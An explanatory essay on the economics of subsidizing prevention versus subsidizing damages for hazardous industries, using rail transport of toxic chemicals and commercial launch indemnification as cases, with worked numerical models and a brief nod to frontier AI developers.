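# Subsidies for Safety or Subsidies for Damages: How to Support Dangerous Industries, and Whether the Answer Holds for Frontier AI

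## What are the two subsidies, and why would a government pay either?

Some businesses, such as railroads that haul chlorine and companies that launch rockets, do work that people rely on but that can badly hurt bystanders when it goes wrong. If the law makes such a firm pay for the harm it causes, the firm may decide that the work is not worth the risk and stop doing it or never start. A government that wants the work to continue can pay part of what the firm spends on preventing accidents, or it can pay part of the damages after an accident. Economists call money for prevention an ex ante subsidy and money for damages an ex post subsidy. The same choice now arises for companies that build the most capable AI systems, which can also harm people who never used them.

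### A cargo that carriers would rather refuse

Chlorine purifies drinking water and anhydrous ammonia fertilizes corn, but both are toxic inhalation hazards, the US term for chemicals that can kill anyone who breathes them. Railroads carried about 100,000 carloads of such chemicals in 2007, roughly 0.3 percent of their traffic, according to *Common Carrier Obligation of Railroads* (2008). This is the transcript of a hearing at which the Surface Transportation Board, the federal regulator of railroad rates and service, asked who should bear the risk of a spill. The board's chairman said the railroads feared "ruinous liability". Edward Hamberger, who led the large railroads' trade association, testified that Norfolk Southern and CSX had both told the board they would stop carrying the chemicals if the law let them.

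US railroads have a common carrier obligation, a legal duty to carry any cargo on reasonable request, which regulators have long interpreted to include hazardous materials. The duty still stands, and Connecticut Public's *Emergency crews in CT get more insight into hazardous rail cargo* (2026) gives an industry estimate of about 2.2 million cars of hazardous material a year.

The railroads worried that a recent accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, could be repeated in the middle of a large city. In January 2005, a Norfolk Southern train ran off the main line there because employees had left a switch in the wrong position. It hit a parked train, and a chlorine car broke open. Nine people died and 75 went to hospital, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Rail Liability Study* (2017), a report to Congress. In *Paying for Risks on the Rails*, a radio report, Hamberger told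 Allee that the damages were $400 million to $500 million, a figure Norfolk Southern would not confirm. The railroad expected to pay only $30 million to $40 million after insurance, so the accident did not come close to ruining it.

If railroads could refuse dangerous cargo, the U.S. Department of Transportation expects that some of it would move to trucks, which crash more often. But a shipment that a railroad wants to refuse may not be worth making. In 2009 Union Pacific declined to quote a price for hauling chlorine about 1,900 miles from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. According to Progressive Railroading's *UP asks STB to examine common carrier obligation to quote chlorine-move rates* (2009), its reason was that all four destinations were within 300 miles of another ample supply.

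Few industries have a duty like the railroads'. Trucking companies may refuse hazardous cargo, and no law can oblige anyone to found a rocket company. In those industries, a government that wants more firms has to make the business attractive to them.

### What each subsidy pays for

*Policy Incentives for Dangerous (But Necessary) Operations* (Serpa and Krishnan, 2016) is the starting point for the theory that compares the two subsidies. It studies industries in which liability drives out firms that society would rather keep. In this paper, an ex ante safety subsidy helps pay for making operations safer, for instance by helping a firm buy safety equipment. An ex post damage subsidy helps pay the costs of an accident, for instance by helping to clean up a toxic spill. Either can be a cost share, which pays a fixed fraction of the bill, or a lump sum.

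The railroads already receive modest help with prevention. At the 2008 hearing, the deputy head of the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, described his department's continuous research on tank car design. A standard it had just proposed would raise the energy a car can absorb in a crash by 500 percent. Public money pays for engineering that the industry would otherwise have to fund or do without. A grant toward the stronger cars themselves would be a more direct subsidy for prevention.

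Commercial space launch offers a much clearer example of money for damages. A US launch company must show, usually with insurance, that it can pay claims from outsiders up to a maximum probable loss that the Federal Aviation Administration calculates. A federal regulation, *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* (eCFR), commits the government to pay up to $1.5 billion above that sum per launch, in 1989 dollars adjusted for inflation. Congress has to provide the money after the accident and approve a plan for paying it out, and the government pays nothing for harm that results from willful misconduct by the company seeking payment. Congress created the arrangement in 1988 to help the industry emerge, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. It has extended the expiry date many times since, and SpaceNews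 reported in December 2024 that the annual defense bill moved it to September 2028.

For the firm, a cap on liability is nearly the same as an ex post subsidy, but a cap leaves victims to bear the losses above the limit. When a commuter train crashed in Los Angeles in 2008, killing 24 passengers, US law capped passenger rail claims at $200 million. The judge who divided the money would otherwise have awarded between $320 million and $350 million, so the victims went short by at least $120 million. With an ex post subsidy, taxpayers would have covered that shortfall.

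### Why customers do not keep the danger in check

The residents of Graniteville were not customers or employees of Norfolk Southern and had no contract with it, so they suffered third-party harm. Economists also call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the bargain that produced it.

Product safety is different because the buyer is usually the person at risk. A maker known for sturdy ladders can charge more, and a maker of flimsy ones loses sales even if nobody sues. A water utility that orders chlorine, by contrast, gains almost nothing from a stronger tank car that protects a town 400 miles up the line, so it will not pay extra for one. The town could in principle pay the railroad to be careful, but thousands of households along the route would have to agree on a sum, and they seldom know what the trains are carrying. When a train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in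 2023, the responding firefighters went more than half an hour without knowing which substances were on board, Connecticut Public reports.

Railroads would have some reason to operate safely even without legal pressure. A derailment wrecks the railroad's own track and delays other freight, and the U.S. Department of Transportation considers these losses a significant incentive for safety. But it also finds that people outside the deal between shipper and carrier bear most of the cost of a catastrophic accident, which liability law exists partly to shift back to those two parties.

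### How much care to take, and whether to operate at all

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes under two main rules. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. US courts judge most rail accidents by negligence, and several environmental statutes impose strict liability for cleanup. Strict liability is simpler to start with because the firm pays an amount equal to the harm.

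The standard argument for it appears in Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of accidents. Write *e* for the firm's care, meaning whatever it does to make accidents less likely, *c(e)* for what that care costs, *p(e)* for the chance of an accident, and *D* for the harm an accident does. Society wants the smallest possible total of

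*c(e)* + *p(e)* × *D*.

The total cost of care and expected harm is smallest where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A firm under strict liability pays for its own care and pays *D* whenever an accident happens, so its expected costs equal that total. By minimizing its own costs, the firm therefore chooses the level of care that is best for society. A court only has to measure the harm, and no official has to work out the right level of care.

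Suppose a spill does $100 million of harm and a carrier can choose among three levels of care. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of a spill | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Heavy | 2.5 | 1% | 1 | 3.5 |

The carrier chooses moderate care, as would anyone who had to bear both the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing them. This holds as long as the carrier can pay the $100 million, which a small railroad often could not.

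The carrier decides both how much care to take and whether to stay in the business. Hamberger described the second decision at the 2008 hearing. After a company has done everything it can to reduce a risk, it asks whether it wants to run the risk that remains, and exits if it does not. Liability rules affect the two decisions differently. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the firm, needs 80 of care and still leaves 30 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful firm pays no damages, so it gains 20 and goes ahead, although the activity costs society 10 more than it yields. Under strict liability, the firm faces the full 110 and stays out, as it should.

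That verdict is right when the firm collects the full value of its work, but often it does not. Suppose the carrier in the table spends another $10 million a year on crews and fuel, bringing its total costs, including accidents, to $13 million. If it earns $12 million, it loses $1 million and leaves. But suppose the chlorine is worth $20 million to the towns that drink the water, and they have no other way to get it. Society then gives up $20 million of benefit to save $13 million of cost, so the exit is a mistake even though the carrier's care was perfect. A subsidy of slightly more than $1 million would have kept the carrier in business and saved society $7 million, minus the cost of raising the tax. Had the chlorine been worth only $12.5 million, the carrier would have been right to leave.

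Buyers often value a product at more than they pay for it. A seller that charges everyone about the same price collects no more from a customer who badly needs the product than from one who barely wants it. A new firm widens this gap by pushing prices down for all buyers, including those who never deal with it, and it can't charge them for that benefit. Firms therefore don't collect the full value they create, so an industry can end up with what Serpa and Krishnan call an inefficiently low number of firms.

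It is hard to establish whether US railroads are in this position. Shippers can challenge rates above 180 percent of a shipment's estimated variable cost, and the regulator's cost model spreads insurance roughly equally across all traffic, so it treats a carload of chlorine as no riskier than a carload of coal. This suggests that rates for dangerous cargo are too low to cover the risk. But a study submitted by CF Industries, a fertilizer maker, found that railroads charged 132.4 percent more for ammonia than for nonhazardous cargo. The U.S. Department of Transportation reviewed this evidence and could not determine whether the rates fell short of the true cost of the risk or reflected monopoly power. If the railroads already collect most of what their service is worth, the argument for paying them public money is weak, even when the cargo is very dangerous.

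### What the government cannot see

A government that does decide to pay lacks two kinds of information. The first is how much care firms take. Firms tend to take less care when someone else bears the loss and nobody can observe the care, a problem called moral hazard. Inspectors can count reinforced tank cars, but they cannot watch every switch at night to check that the crew resets it, and the Graniteville crash happened because a crew had not. Insurers deal with moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer. The largest US railroads, for example, typically cover about the first $50 million of claims themselves.

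The chemical industry has made the same argument against the railroads. Canadian Pacific Kansas City, a large carrier, requires companies that ship toxic inhalation hazards to hold at least $100 million of insurance and to bear spill liabilities that do not arise from the railroad's own negligence or willful misconduct. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical makers' trade group, objected in a letter to the regulator, *Railroad Liability and Insurance Requirements for Shipments of Hazardous Materials* (2023), that this weakens the incentives of the party that controls the train. The railroad still pays for its own negligence, which weakens the objection. The Surface Transportation Board (2023) replied that it would monitor the effect on service. The dispute shows that buyers, rather than taxpayers, can sometimes bear part of a dangerous firm's liability.

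The other gap is that the government doesn't know how easily each firm could become safer. Two carriers may apply for the same help, one with new track and experienced crews that could halve its spills for $1 million, the other needing $4 million to do the same. Each carrier knows its own costs, but the government sees only the applications, and each applicant has reason to describe itself in whatever way brings the larger check. This is the problem of hidden type, where a firm's type is its ability to become safe. Insurers face a similar problem, adverse selection, when the customers who most want a policy are the most likely to claim. Serpa and Krishnan include both gaps in their model, and their answer depends on whether society gains more from safer firms or from more competition among them.

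### Does a subsidy reward danger?

Many people will feel that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does should close, rather than be paid to stay open. Francis Mulvey, the board's vice chairman, came close to this view in 2008. He said that many firms run the risk of catastrophe, and that sympathy for the railroads' fears was no reason to "shield the railroads from their share of the responsibility". The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, later told the Department of Transportation that protecting railroads from the full cost of accidents would discourage them from investing in safety.

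The first part of the objection fails whenever buyers gain enough, as in the chlorine example, where the carrier was worth keeping even after counting every expected injury against it. The concern about safety is more serious, and the reply depends on what the payment is tied to. A carrier receives a subsidy for a stronger tank car only if it buys the car. It receives a subsidy for damages only after it has hurt somebody, and a flat payment for staying in business whether or not it does either. The launch program pays toward damages, but it normally leaves the first layer of claims with the company and its insurer. The government pays from the first dollar only once the required insurance period has ended, or where policies usually exclude a risk because nobody sells cover for it at a reasonable rate. The program's effect on care therefore depends on how much of the harm a launch company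 could do falls within that first layer.

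## If firms pay for all the harm they cause, which subsidy distorts safety less?

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes already has an incentive to take the right amount of care. Subsidizing only its safety costs leads it to spend too much on safety, and subsidizing only its damages leads it to spend too little. Paying an equal fraction of both costs, or a fixed sum, keeps the firm in business without changing how much care it takes. If a government can use only one of the two subsidies, subsidizing the larger cost usually distorts safety less.

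### A firm that should stay but leaves

In this invented example, with all sums in millions of dollars a year, a chemical carrier's accident does harm *D* = 100, and strict liability makes the carrier pay for all of it. With no care, the carrier has a 0.4 chance of an accident each year. This is far higher than any real railroad's chance, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The carrier's care, *e*, is the amount by which it lowers that chance, to 0.4 − *e*. Care costs (*k*/2)*e*², where *k* = 500 and a higher *k* means more expensive care. Because *e* is squared, each further cut of the same size costs more than the one before. Cutting the chance from 0.4 to 0.3 costs 2.5, and cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 costs another 7.5.

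The carrier chooses *e* to minimize its accident costs, which are the cost of care plus expected damages:

(*k*/2)*e*² + (0.4 − *e*)*D*.

Taking slightly more care raises the cost of care by *ke* per unit and lowers expected damages by *D* per unit. The carrier chooses the level where the two are equal, *e* = *D*/*k* = 0.2. It then spends 10 on care and expects to pay 20 in damages, for a total of 30. Under strict liability, this is also the best level of care for society. Any other level wastes (*k*/2)(*e* − 0.2)², so the waste grows with the square of the error.

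Suppose the carrier earns 27 before these costs, which total 30. It would lose 3 by operating, so it leaves. But its buyers would have gained 8 beyond what they paid, so society would gain 27 + 8 − 30 = 5 if it stayed. A government that wants to keep it has to cover the loss of 3.

### Four ways to close the gap

Each scheme below brings the carrier exactly to the point of breaking even.

| The government pays | Care, *e* | Chance of accident | Cost of care | Expected damages | Total accident cost | Public money |
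|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1% of care | 0.26 | 14% | 16.9 | 14 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| 14.0% of damages | 0.172 | 22.8% | 7.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% of both | 0.2 | 20% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 |
| A lump sum of 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 |

When the government pays a share of the carrier's spending on care, the carrier spends too much, paying an extra 6.9 to avoid 6 of expected harm. When the government pays a share of damages instead, accidents cost the carrier less, so it spends 2.6 less on care and expected harm rises by 2.8. Because the carrier only breaks even in both cases, taxpayers cover the original gap of 3 plus all the waste. The scheme that distorts care least therefore also costs the government least.

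One formula covers all four. If the government pays a fraction *s* of the cost of care and a fraction *d* of the damages, the carrier minimizes

(1 − *s*)(*k*/2)*e*² + (1 − *d*)(0.4 − *e*)*D*.

It now stops where (1 − *s*)*ke* = (1 − *d*)*D*, which gives

*e* = (1 − *d*)*D* / ((1 − *s*)*k*).

When *s* and *d* are equal, the two brackets cancel and care returns to *D*/*k*. A carrier that pays 90 percent of both bills pays 90 percent of the total at every level of care, so the cheapest level stays the same. This result does not depend on the cost of care being quadratic or on any other detail of the example. A small mismatch between the shares also wastes little. If the government paid 12 percent of care and 10 percent of damages, care would rise to about 0.205 and the waste would be about 0.005. A lump sum is neutral because nothing the carrier does about safety changes the amount.

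Serpa and Krishnan also recommend combining the two subsidies in some circumstances, but their model includes hidden types, which this example leaves out.

### When one subsidy has to do the work

In the table, subsidizing damages wastes 0.2 and subsidizing care wastes 0.9. Firms pay more for damages than for care, so a subsidy can give them the same amount of money by covering a smaller share of damages, and a smaller share changes how much care they take by less.

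The ranking reverses, and the safety subsidy distorts less, where firms spend far more on prevention than they expect to pay in damages. Suppose the chance of an accident without care were 0.25 rather than 0.4. The carrier would still choose *e* = 0.2 and spend 10 on care, but its expected damages would be only 5. If it again fell short by a tenth of its accident costs, which is now 1.5, closing the gap by subsidizing care would waste 0.2, while closing it by subsidizing damages would waste 0.4.

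In these figures, a dollar lost to too much care counts the same as a dollar lost to too little. People who live beside the track may disagree, since their chance of an accident is 22.8 percent under the damage subsidy and 14 percent under the safety subsidy. They would have no reason to mind if a court's award fully made up for the harm, but no award does that for someone who is killed. If the figure of 100 leaves out part of what victims lose, it is better to err toward too much care than too little.

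How much better depends on the size of the omission. If preventing an accident were really worth 130, the best level of care would be 130/500 = 0.26, which is what the carrier chooses when the government pays 23.1 percent of the cost of its care. The safety subsidy on its own would then be the right policy, and the neutral schemes would leave care too low. Such an omission can occur when courts undercount harm or when a firm cannot pay for all of it.

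It can also happen when other firms learn from one firm's safety work. *It's All in the Mix!* (Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen, 2014) models two polluters that pay for all the harm they do and can invest in research on cleaner technology. Part of each firm's research also improves the other firm's technology, but liability doesn't reward either firm for that. A research subsidy corrects this if it equals the benefit that one more unit of research brings to the other firm. The firm that does research more cheaply should get the higher rate, because its discoveries go to a firm with worse technology, which gains more from each improvement. Setting these rates requires knowing each firm's research costs. For the carrier, the argument supports public money for designing a better valve that everyone can copy, but not for buying valves that protect only its own cars.

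### What the government has to observe

A government can pay a share of damages without knowing how the firm operates, because it needs only the court's judgment or a settlement it trusts. The weakness of the scheme is that it doesn't reward the firm for how it operates.

To subsidize a share of the cost of care, the government must distinguish spending on safety from other spending. A new locomotive may be both safer and faster, and the carrier has an incentive to report its whole price as safety spending. The crew's vigilance is also a form of care, but there is no receipt for it that the government could reimburse.

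Equal shares work only if the government shares in the cost of all the care. Suppose the carrier's care consists of two equally useful kinds, equipment and vigilance, and each lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 when the carrier chooses freely. If the government pays the same share of damages and equipment but cannot see vigilance, it must pay 11.7 percent rather than 10 to close the gap of 3. Equipment stays at 0.1 because the two subsidies cancel out, but vigilance falls to 0.088. The total accident cost rises only from 30 to 30.07, so the scheme still does better than either subsidy alone. In an industry where nearly all care is vigilance, though, it would in effect be a plain damage subsidy.

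Research on pollution offers a more general reason to avoid subsidizing particular inputs. *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality* (Spulber, 1985) shows that rules aimed at specific equipment or materials do worse than a charge on the pollution itself, because firms need to choose the right mix of inputs as well as the right amount. An emissions charge leaves that choice to the firm, as strict liability does for accidents.

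A lump sum requires no information about care or damages beyond what the courts already collect. In *Accidents Happen*, Sproul and Zilberman (2011) study an industry in which the regulator cannot see how careful or how risky each firm is, but can measure the harm and trace it to its source. They find that a fixed payment in advance, combined with strict liability, produces the right level of care. If the payment comes only after an accident, care falls, because a firm that avoids the accident also loses the payment. For the carrier, a fixed payment of 14 after each accident has the same effect as the 14 percent share of damages. Sproul and Zilberman also reject paying firms for the damage they contain during an accident, because a worse accident leaves more to contain and would therefore earn the firm more.

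Their firms start with no liability, and paying them enough to accept it is expensive. If the carrier were not liable for accidents, it would take no care, pay nothing and keep its 27, so it would want 30 a year to volunteer for strict liability. It needs only 3 when the law already holds it liable.

All four schemes also require the government to know the size of the gap. A carrier that needs 3 will say it needs 5, and the government may not be able to work out the true figure from the carrier's accounts, because it would have to judge what the business could earn under good management.

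### Taxes, subsidies and the number of firms

Economists made an older version of this argument about pollution. In their survey, *Environmental Economics*, Cropper and Oates (1992) derive the basic rule that a polluter should face a price equal to the harm done by one more unit of pollution. A tax can set that price, and so can a subsidy for each unit the firm does not emit, because the firm loses the payment if it emits the unit.

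Strict liability works like the tax, since each accident costs the carrier 100. The matching subsidy would reward the carrier for having fewer accidents than it would with no care. The carrier would receive 40 at the start of the year and repay 100 after each accident. An accident would still cost it 100, so it would choose the same *e* = 0.2. But whereas liability leaves it with accident costs of 30, the subsidy would exceed those costs by 10. A carrier that lost 9 a year on its ordinary business would therefore enter the industry to collect the subsidy. If its buyers gained 8, society would lose 31 (9 + 30 − 8).

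Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, admit that a polluter's request for such help can resemble a robber asking his victims to pay for his reform. Their more serious objection is that subsidies can attract new firms. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, credits them as the first to recognize that a subsidy can reduce each firm's pollution and still increase the industry's. Ten carriers that face no liability and take no care have four accidents a year in total. The subsidy halves each carrier's accident rate, but if it attracts eleven more carriers, the total rises to 4.2.

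Kohn explains the mechanism with a simple case in which pollution rises in proportion to output and firms have no equipment for cleaning it up. Each firm produces less to collect the subsidy, which lowers its average costs. The resulting profits attract new firms until competition pushes the price below its original level. If the price stayed above that level, a firm could refuse the subsidy, expand and make a profit. Buyers purchase more at the lower price, so total output and pollution rise. Pollution can fall instead if firms can install cleaning equipment, or if new firms bid up the pay of scarce managers, which limits how many firms enter.

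The effect on the number of firms is more dependable than the effect on pollution. Finkelshtain and Kislev (2004), in *Taxes and subsidies in a polluting and politically powerful industry*, derive it for a subsidy that pays a firm *s* for each unit by which its output, *q*, falls below a benchmark, *q̄*. The payment, *s*(*q̄* − *q*), is equivalent to a tax of *s* on every unit plus a fixed sum of *sq̄* for being in the business. The tax reduces each firm's output, and the fixed sum attracts more firms. Finkelshtain and Kislev list Polinsky (1979), *Notes on the Symmetry of Taxes and Subsidies in Pollution Control*, among several studies that conclude a tax is more efficient because it leaves fewer firms, less pollution and lower production costs. Taxes and subsidies also push market structure in opposite directions when a few large firms dominate, according to *The effect of emission taxes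 and abatement subsidies on market structure*.

The subsidy is meant to bring more firms into a dangerous industry that has too few. Baumol and Oates distrusted fixed payments for being in business, such as the lump sum of 3, because they encourage entry, but here that effect is useful. The lump sum becomes harmful when it also brings in firms that are not worth having. Another carrier might have the same earnings and costs, but buyers who gain only 1. Society would lose 2 if that carrier stayed, yet the same lump sum would keep it in business, as would any of the other three schemes.

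The case for any subsidy therefore rests on the gain that buyers receive and the firm does not collect. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, finds that when many small firms compete and pay for all the harm they do, liability alone produces the right output, level of safety and number of firms. In such a market, one more firm is too small to move the price, so it collects the full value of what it adds. There is no uncollected gain like the 8 above, and a firm that leaves the market is right to do so. Without liability, a tax on output combined with a subsidy for safety works while the number of firms is fixed, but fails once firms can enter and leave. A fine on accidents combined with a safety subsidy can still work. In some cases, however, the government should tax safety instead of subsidizing it, because a fine set by the harm from the last unit of output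 can exceed the average harm and lead firms to take too much care.

Pezzey (1992), in *The Symmetry between Controlling Pollution by Price and Controlling It by Quantity*, argues that a combined charge and subsidy can be efficient even in the long run, and that economists missed this because of what they assumed about entry and exit. If a firm kept its payment after closing and new firms received nothing, the payment would not affect whether firms enter or leave. That would answer the older objection to subsidies, but it would not help here, because the carrier would still leave after taking its 3.

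### The cost of public money

Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. If the extra cost is 30 cents, raising 3 for the carrier costs an extra 0.9, and the gain from keeping the carrier falls from 5 to 4.1. Under a neutral scheme, buyers must then gain at least 3.9, rather than 3, for the subsidy to be worth paying. The threshold is about 4.2 if the subsidy covers only a share of damages and 5.1 if it covers only a share of care.

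Sproul and Zilberman propose a compulsory insurance pool that gives firms the right incentives and on average costs taxpayers nothing. But the money stays in the industry, so on average none is left for the people the accidents harm.

Lobbying can make subsidies even more expensive. Finkelshtain and Kislev show that political pressure pushes a pollution tax below the harm it is meant to reflect and a subsidy above it. If carriers successfully lobbied to raise the lump sum from 3 to 6, their care would not change, but taxpayers would pay twice as much and more firms with little value to buyers would stay in business. If they instead won a subsidy for a larger share of care alone or damages alone, it would also distort safety more.

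The largest cost may come from paying firms that would have stayed without help. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) makes this point about US subsidies for clean technology, some of which go to people who would have bought the same things anyway. Suppose five other carriers earn enough to stay without help, and the government cannot tell them from the one that would leave. It would have to pay 3 to each of the six, or 18 in total, and raising that money would cost the economy 5.4. Keeping the sixth carrier is worth 5, so the government should let it leave, even though the payment would not distort how much care any carrier takes.

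## Which subsidy is best when the government cannot tell which firms are safe?

Serpa and Krishnan conclude that the government should subsidize only prevention when society gains more from safer operations than from extra competition. When competition matters more, the government should also pay part of firms' damages. A likely reason is that the two subsidies help different firms. Paying part of the cost of prevention most helps firms that can prevent accidents cheaply, while paying part of the damages most helps firms that have many accidents. The government can therefore use its choice of subsidy to influence which firms stay, without having to identify the safe ones.

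### The model and its result

In Serpa and Krishnan's model, only the firm knows how well it can improve its reliability (its safety from accidents) and how much it invests in doing so. The government acts as a social planner, weighing everyone's gains and losses, and offers subsidies to discourage firms from leaving the market.

The definitions of the subsidies imply that the government first announces what it will pay, and each firm then decides whether to stay and how much to invest. If an accident then happens, the firm and the government split the cost.

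The planner wants reliable firms and wants enough of them to compete. These aims can conflict because some of the firms it could keep in the market are not very safe. If the social value of reliability outweighs the benefit of competition, the best policy uses only ex ante subsidies, which help firms pay for prevention. If the benefit of competition is greater, the best policy combines these with ex post subsidies, which help firms pay for damages.

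Serpa's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Essays on supply chain management*, contains an earlier version with the same conclusion. In that version, liability discourages firms from entering a market rather than driving them out. The difference matters in practice because a government can look up an established railroad's accident record, but a new company, such as a young AI developer, has none.

The abstracts of both versions give the result but not what the ex ante payment depends on, which is a puzzle if the government cannot observe investment. The example below is an interpretation of why the result might hold, and Serpa and Krishnan may derive it differently.

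### What each subsidy is worth to two carriers

The chemical carrier from the earlier example has *k* = 500. A second carrier has *k* = 1000, so the same reduction in risk costs it twice as much. As before, an accident does harm of 100, and each carrier starts with a 0.4 chance of one. All sums are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Safer carrier (*k* = 500) | Less safe carrier (*k* = 1000) |
|---|---|---|
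| Chance of an accident | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of care | 10 | 5 |
| Expected damages | 20 | 30 |
| Total accident cost | 30 | 35 |
| Saving if the government pays 20% of damages | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Saving if the government pays 20% of care | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Saving if the government pays 20% of both | 6 | 7 |

The less safe carrier takes less care because care costs it more, so it spends less on prevention and more on damages. It therefore gets more money than the safer carrier from a damage subsidy and less from a safety subsidy. If the government pays 20 percent of either prevention or damages, but not both, a carrier saves slightly more than 20 percent of its original spending on that item because it also adjusts its care. Under a damage subsidy, for example, the safer carrier saves 4 on its original damages and another 0.4 by taking less care now that accidents cost it less.

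If the government pays a fraction *s* of care and *d* of damages, a carrier's lowest possible accident cost is

0.4(1 − *d*)*D* − (1 − *d*)²*D*² / (2*k*(1 − *s*)).

The first term is the same for both carriers. The second is larger for the safer carrier, giving it a cost advantage of 5(1 − *d*)²/(1 − *s*). This advantage is 5 with no subsidy or with a lump sum. It grows to 6.25 if the government pays 20 percent of the cost of care (*s* = 0.2) and shrinks to 3.2 if it pays 20 percent of damages (*d* = 0.2).

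This pattern depends on how the carriers differ. Serpa and Krishnan's firms differ in their ability to improve reliability, which corresponds to *k*. Suppose instead that both carriers had *k* = 500 but one started from a 0.5 chance of an accident, perhaps because its track runs through mountains. Both would spend 10 on care, so a safety subsidy would help them equally. A subsidy that paid 20 percent of damages would still help the more dangerous carrier more, saving it 6.4 and the other carrier 4.4.

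Regulation can reverse this pattern. If the law required both carriers to reduce the chance of an accident to 20 percent, the less safe carrier would have to spend 20 on care. A subsidy covering a fifth of that spending would save it 4, compared with 2.5 for the safer carrier. A safety subsidy favors able firms only where firms choose how much to spend, so a government that already enforces a strict standard may give most of the money to the firms that find the standard hardest to meet.

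### Keeping one carrier or both

Now suppose that neither carrier can cover its accident costs. The safer one still earns 27 before accident costs and loses 3 after paying them, and its customers gain 8 beyond what they pay. The less safe one earns 33 before accident costs and loses 2 after paying them. It earns more because its customers have few alternatives and already pay all that the service is worth to them. If it stays, society loses 2, unless its presence also benefits buyers in general, for example by giving them an alternative if the other carrier raises its rates. The government knows that both kinds of carrier exist but cannot tell which is which, so it has to offer both the same terms.

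| The government pays | Who stays | Society's gain if competition is worth 0 | Society's gain if competition is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.1% of care | Safer carrier only | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 28.6% of care | Both | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 14.0% of damages | Both | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| 10% of both | Both | 3 | 9 |

If competition has no value, the government does best to pay 23.1 percent of each carrier's spending on care. This saves the safer carrier the 3 it needs to stay, but saves the less safe carrier only 1.5, so the less safe carrier leaves. The safer carrier wastes 0.9 on excessive care, which is less than the 2 society would lose if the less safe carrier stayed.

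If competition is worth 6, society wants both carriers. A safety subsidy large enough to keep the less safe one in the market makes both overspend on care, at a total cost of 2.4. Paying a tenth of both safety spending and damages keeps both carriers without distorting their care. This combined subsidy becomes the better policy once competition is worth more than 1.1. These figures leave out the cost of raising public money.

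Both halves of this example resemble the published result but don't match it exactly. When competition is worth nothing, the government could do slightly better by paying 21.3 percent of care and 2 percent of damages. The less safe carrier would still leave, and waste would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The example therefore favors relying mostly on the safety subsidy, whereas Serpa and Krishnan find it optimal to use only that subsidy. When society wants both carriers, paying each a lump sum of 3 does as well as equal shares.

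The example also relies on the less safe carrier being nearer to breaking even. If that carrier also earned only 27, it would lose 8. Under any of the schemes, a subsidy just large enough to keep the safer carrier would then be too small to keep the less safe one, and the government could use equal shares or a lump sum without attracting a firm it did not want. Distorting care to sort firms makes sense only where dangerous firms are otherwise more profitable. That can happen when they have captive customers or entered a market early.

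Reliability could also outweigh competition because courts undercount harm. In the earlier case, where preventing an accident was really worth 130, paying 23.1 percent of the cost of care corrected the safer carrier's level of care, and it would do the same for the less safe carrier. A safety subsidy would then improve every firm's care and also affect which firms stay in the market.

### Why help with damages can be the cheaper way to keep a firm

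Serpa and Krishnan's article had five citations in EconPapers, an index of economics research, in March 2025. The closest comparable models concern other kinds of subsidy. Several support paying for failure in some circumstances, mainly because less money goes to firms that would have stayed anyway.

Suppose the safer carrier now earns enough to stay without help, the less safe one still needs 2, and the government wants to keep both. Because it cannot tell them apart, it pays both. A safety subsidy has to cover 28.6 percent of care, which costs 2.8 for the carrier that needs help and 5.6 for the one that does not. A lump sum costs 2 for each. A damage subsidy has to cover 6.6 percent of damages, which costs about 2 for the less safe carrier and only 1.4 for the safer one, because it has fewer accidents. If raising a dollar costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the best policy is to pay about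 6 percent of damages and 2 percent of care. The published result also favors a combination, although in this example it barely improves on the damage subsidy alone.

The same logic appears in *Why conditional subsidies for risky innovative green projects should be prefered to flat subsidies* (Meunier and Ponssard, 2018), a paper on green technology. A firm pays a fixed cost to start a project that may succeed or fail. Success earns the firm a private return and also benefits everyone else, while failure yields nothing. The firm knows the project's chance of success and can raise it with effort, but the government observes neither the chance nor the effort. The government can offer one payment for success and another for failure, on the same terms for all projects.

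Suppose a project costs 60 to start and, if it succeeds, is worth 100 to the firm and 40 to others. With a 50 percent chance of success, the firm expects to lose 10, so it does not start, although society would gain 10. The government can cover the firm's expected loss with a flat payment of 10, a payment of 20 for success or a payment of 20 for failure. But a firm with a 90 percent chance of success would start without help. It would receive 10 from the flat payment, 18 on average from the payment for success and only 2 on average from the payment for failure. Meunier and Ponssard prove that the government should reward failure when firms' chances of success are the only thing it cannot see.

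Rewarding failure weakens a firm's incentive to work hard. A firm that receives 20 for failing gains only 80 more from success than from failure, whereas the ideal incentive would be 140, the full value of success to the firm and everyone else. When effort is the only thing the government cannot see, it should therefore reward success. When it also cannot tell which kinds of project it faces, the best policy moves from rewarding success toward rewarding failure as that uncertainty grows. Failure payments are most suitable when projects vary widely and effort is expensive, because rewards for success would then go to many firms that did not need them and would do little to increase effort.

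Meunier and Ponssard apply these results to a €10 billion French program that began in 2010. Meunier and Ponssard (2023) examine repayable advances, which are public loans that a firm pays back only if its project succeeds. These loans therefore reward failure, and governments already use them.

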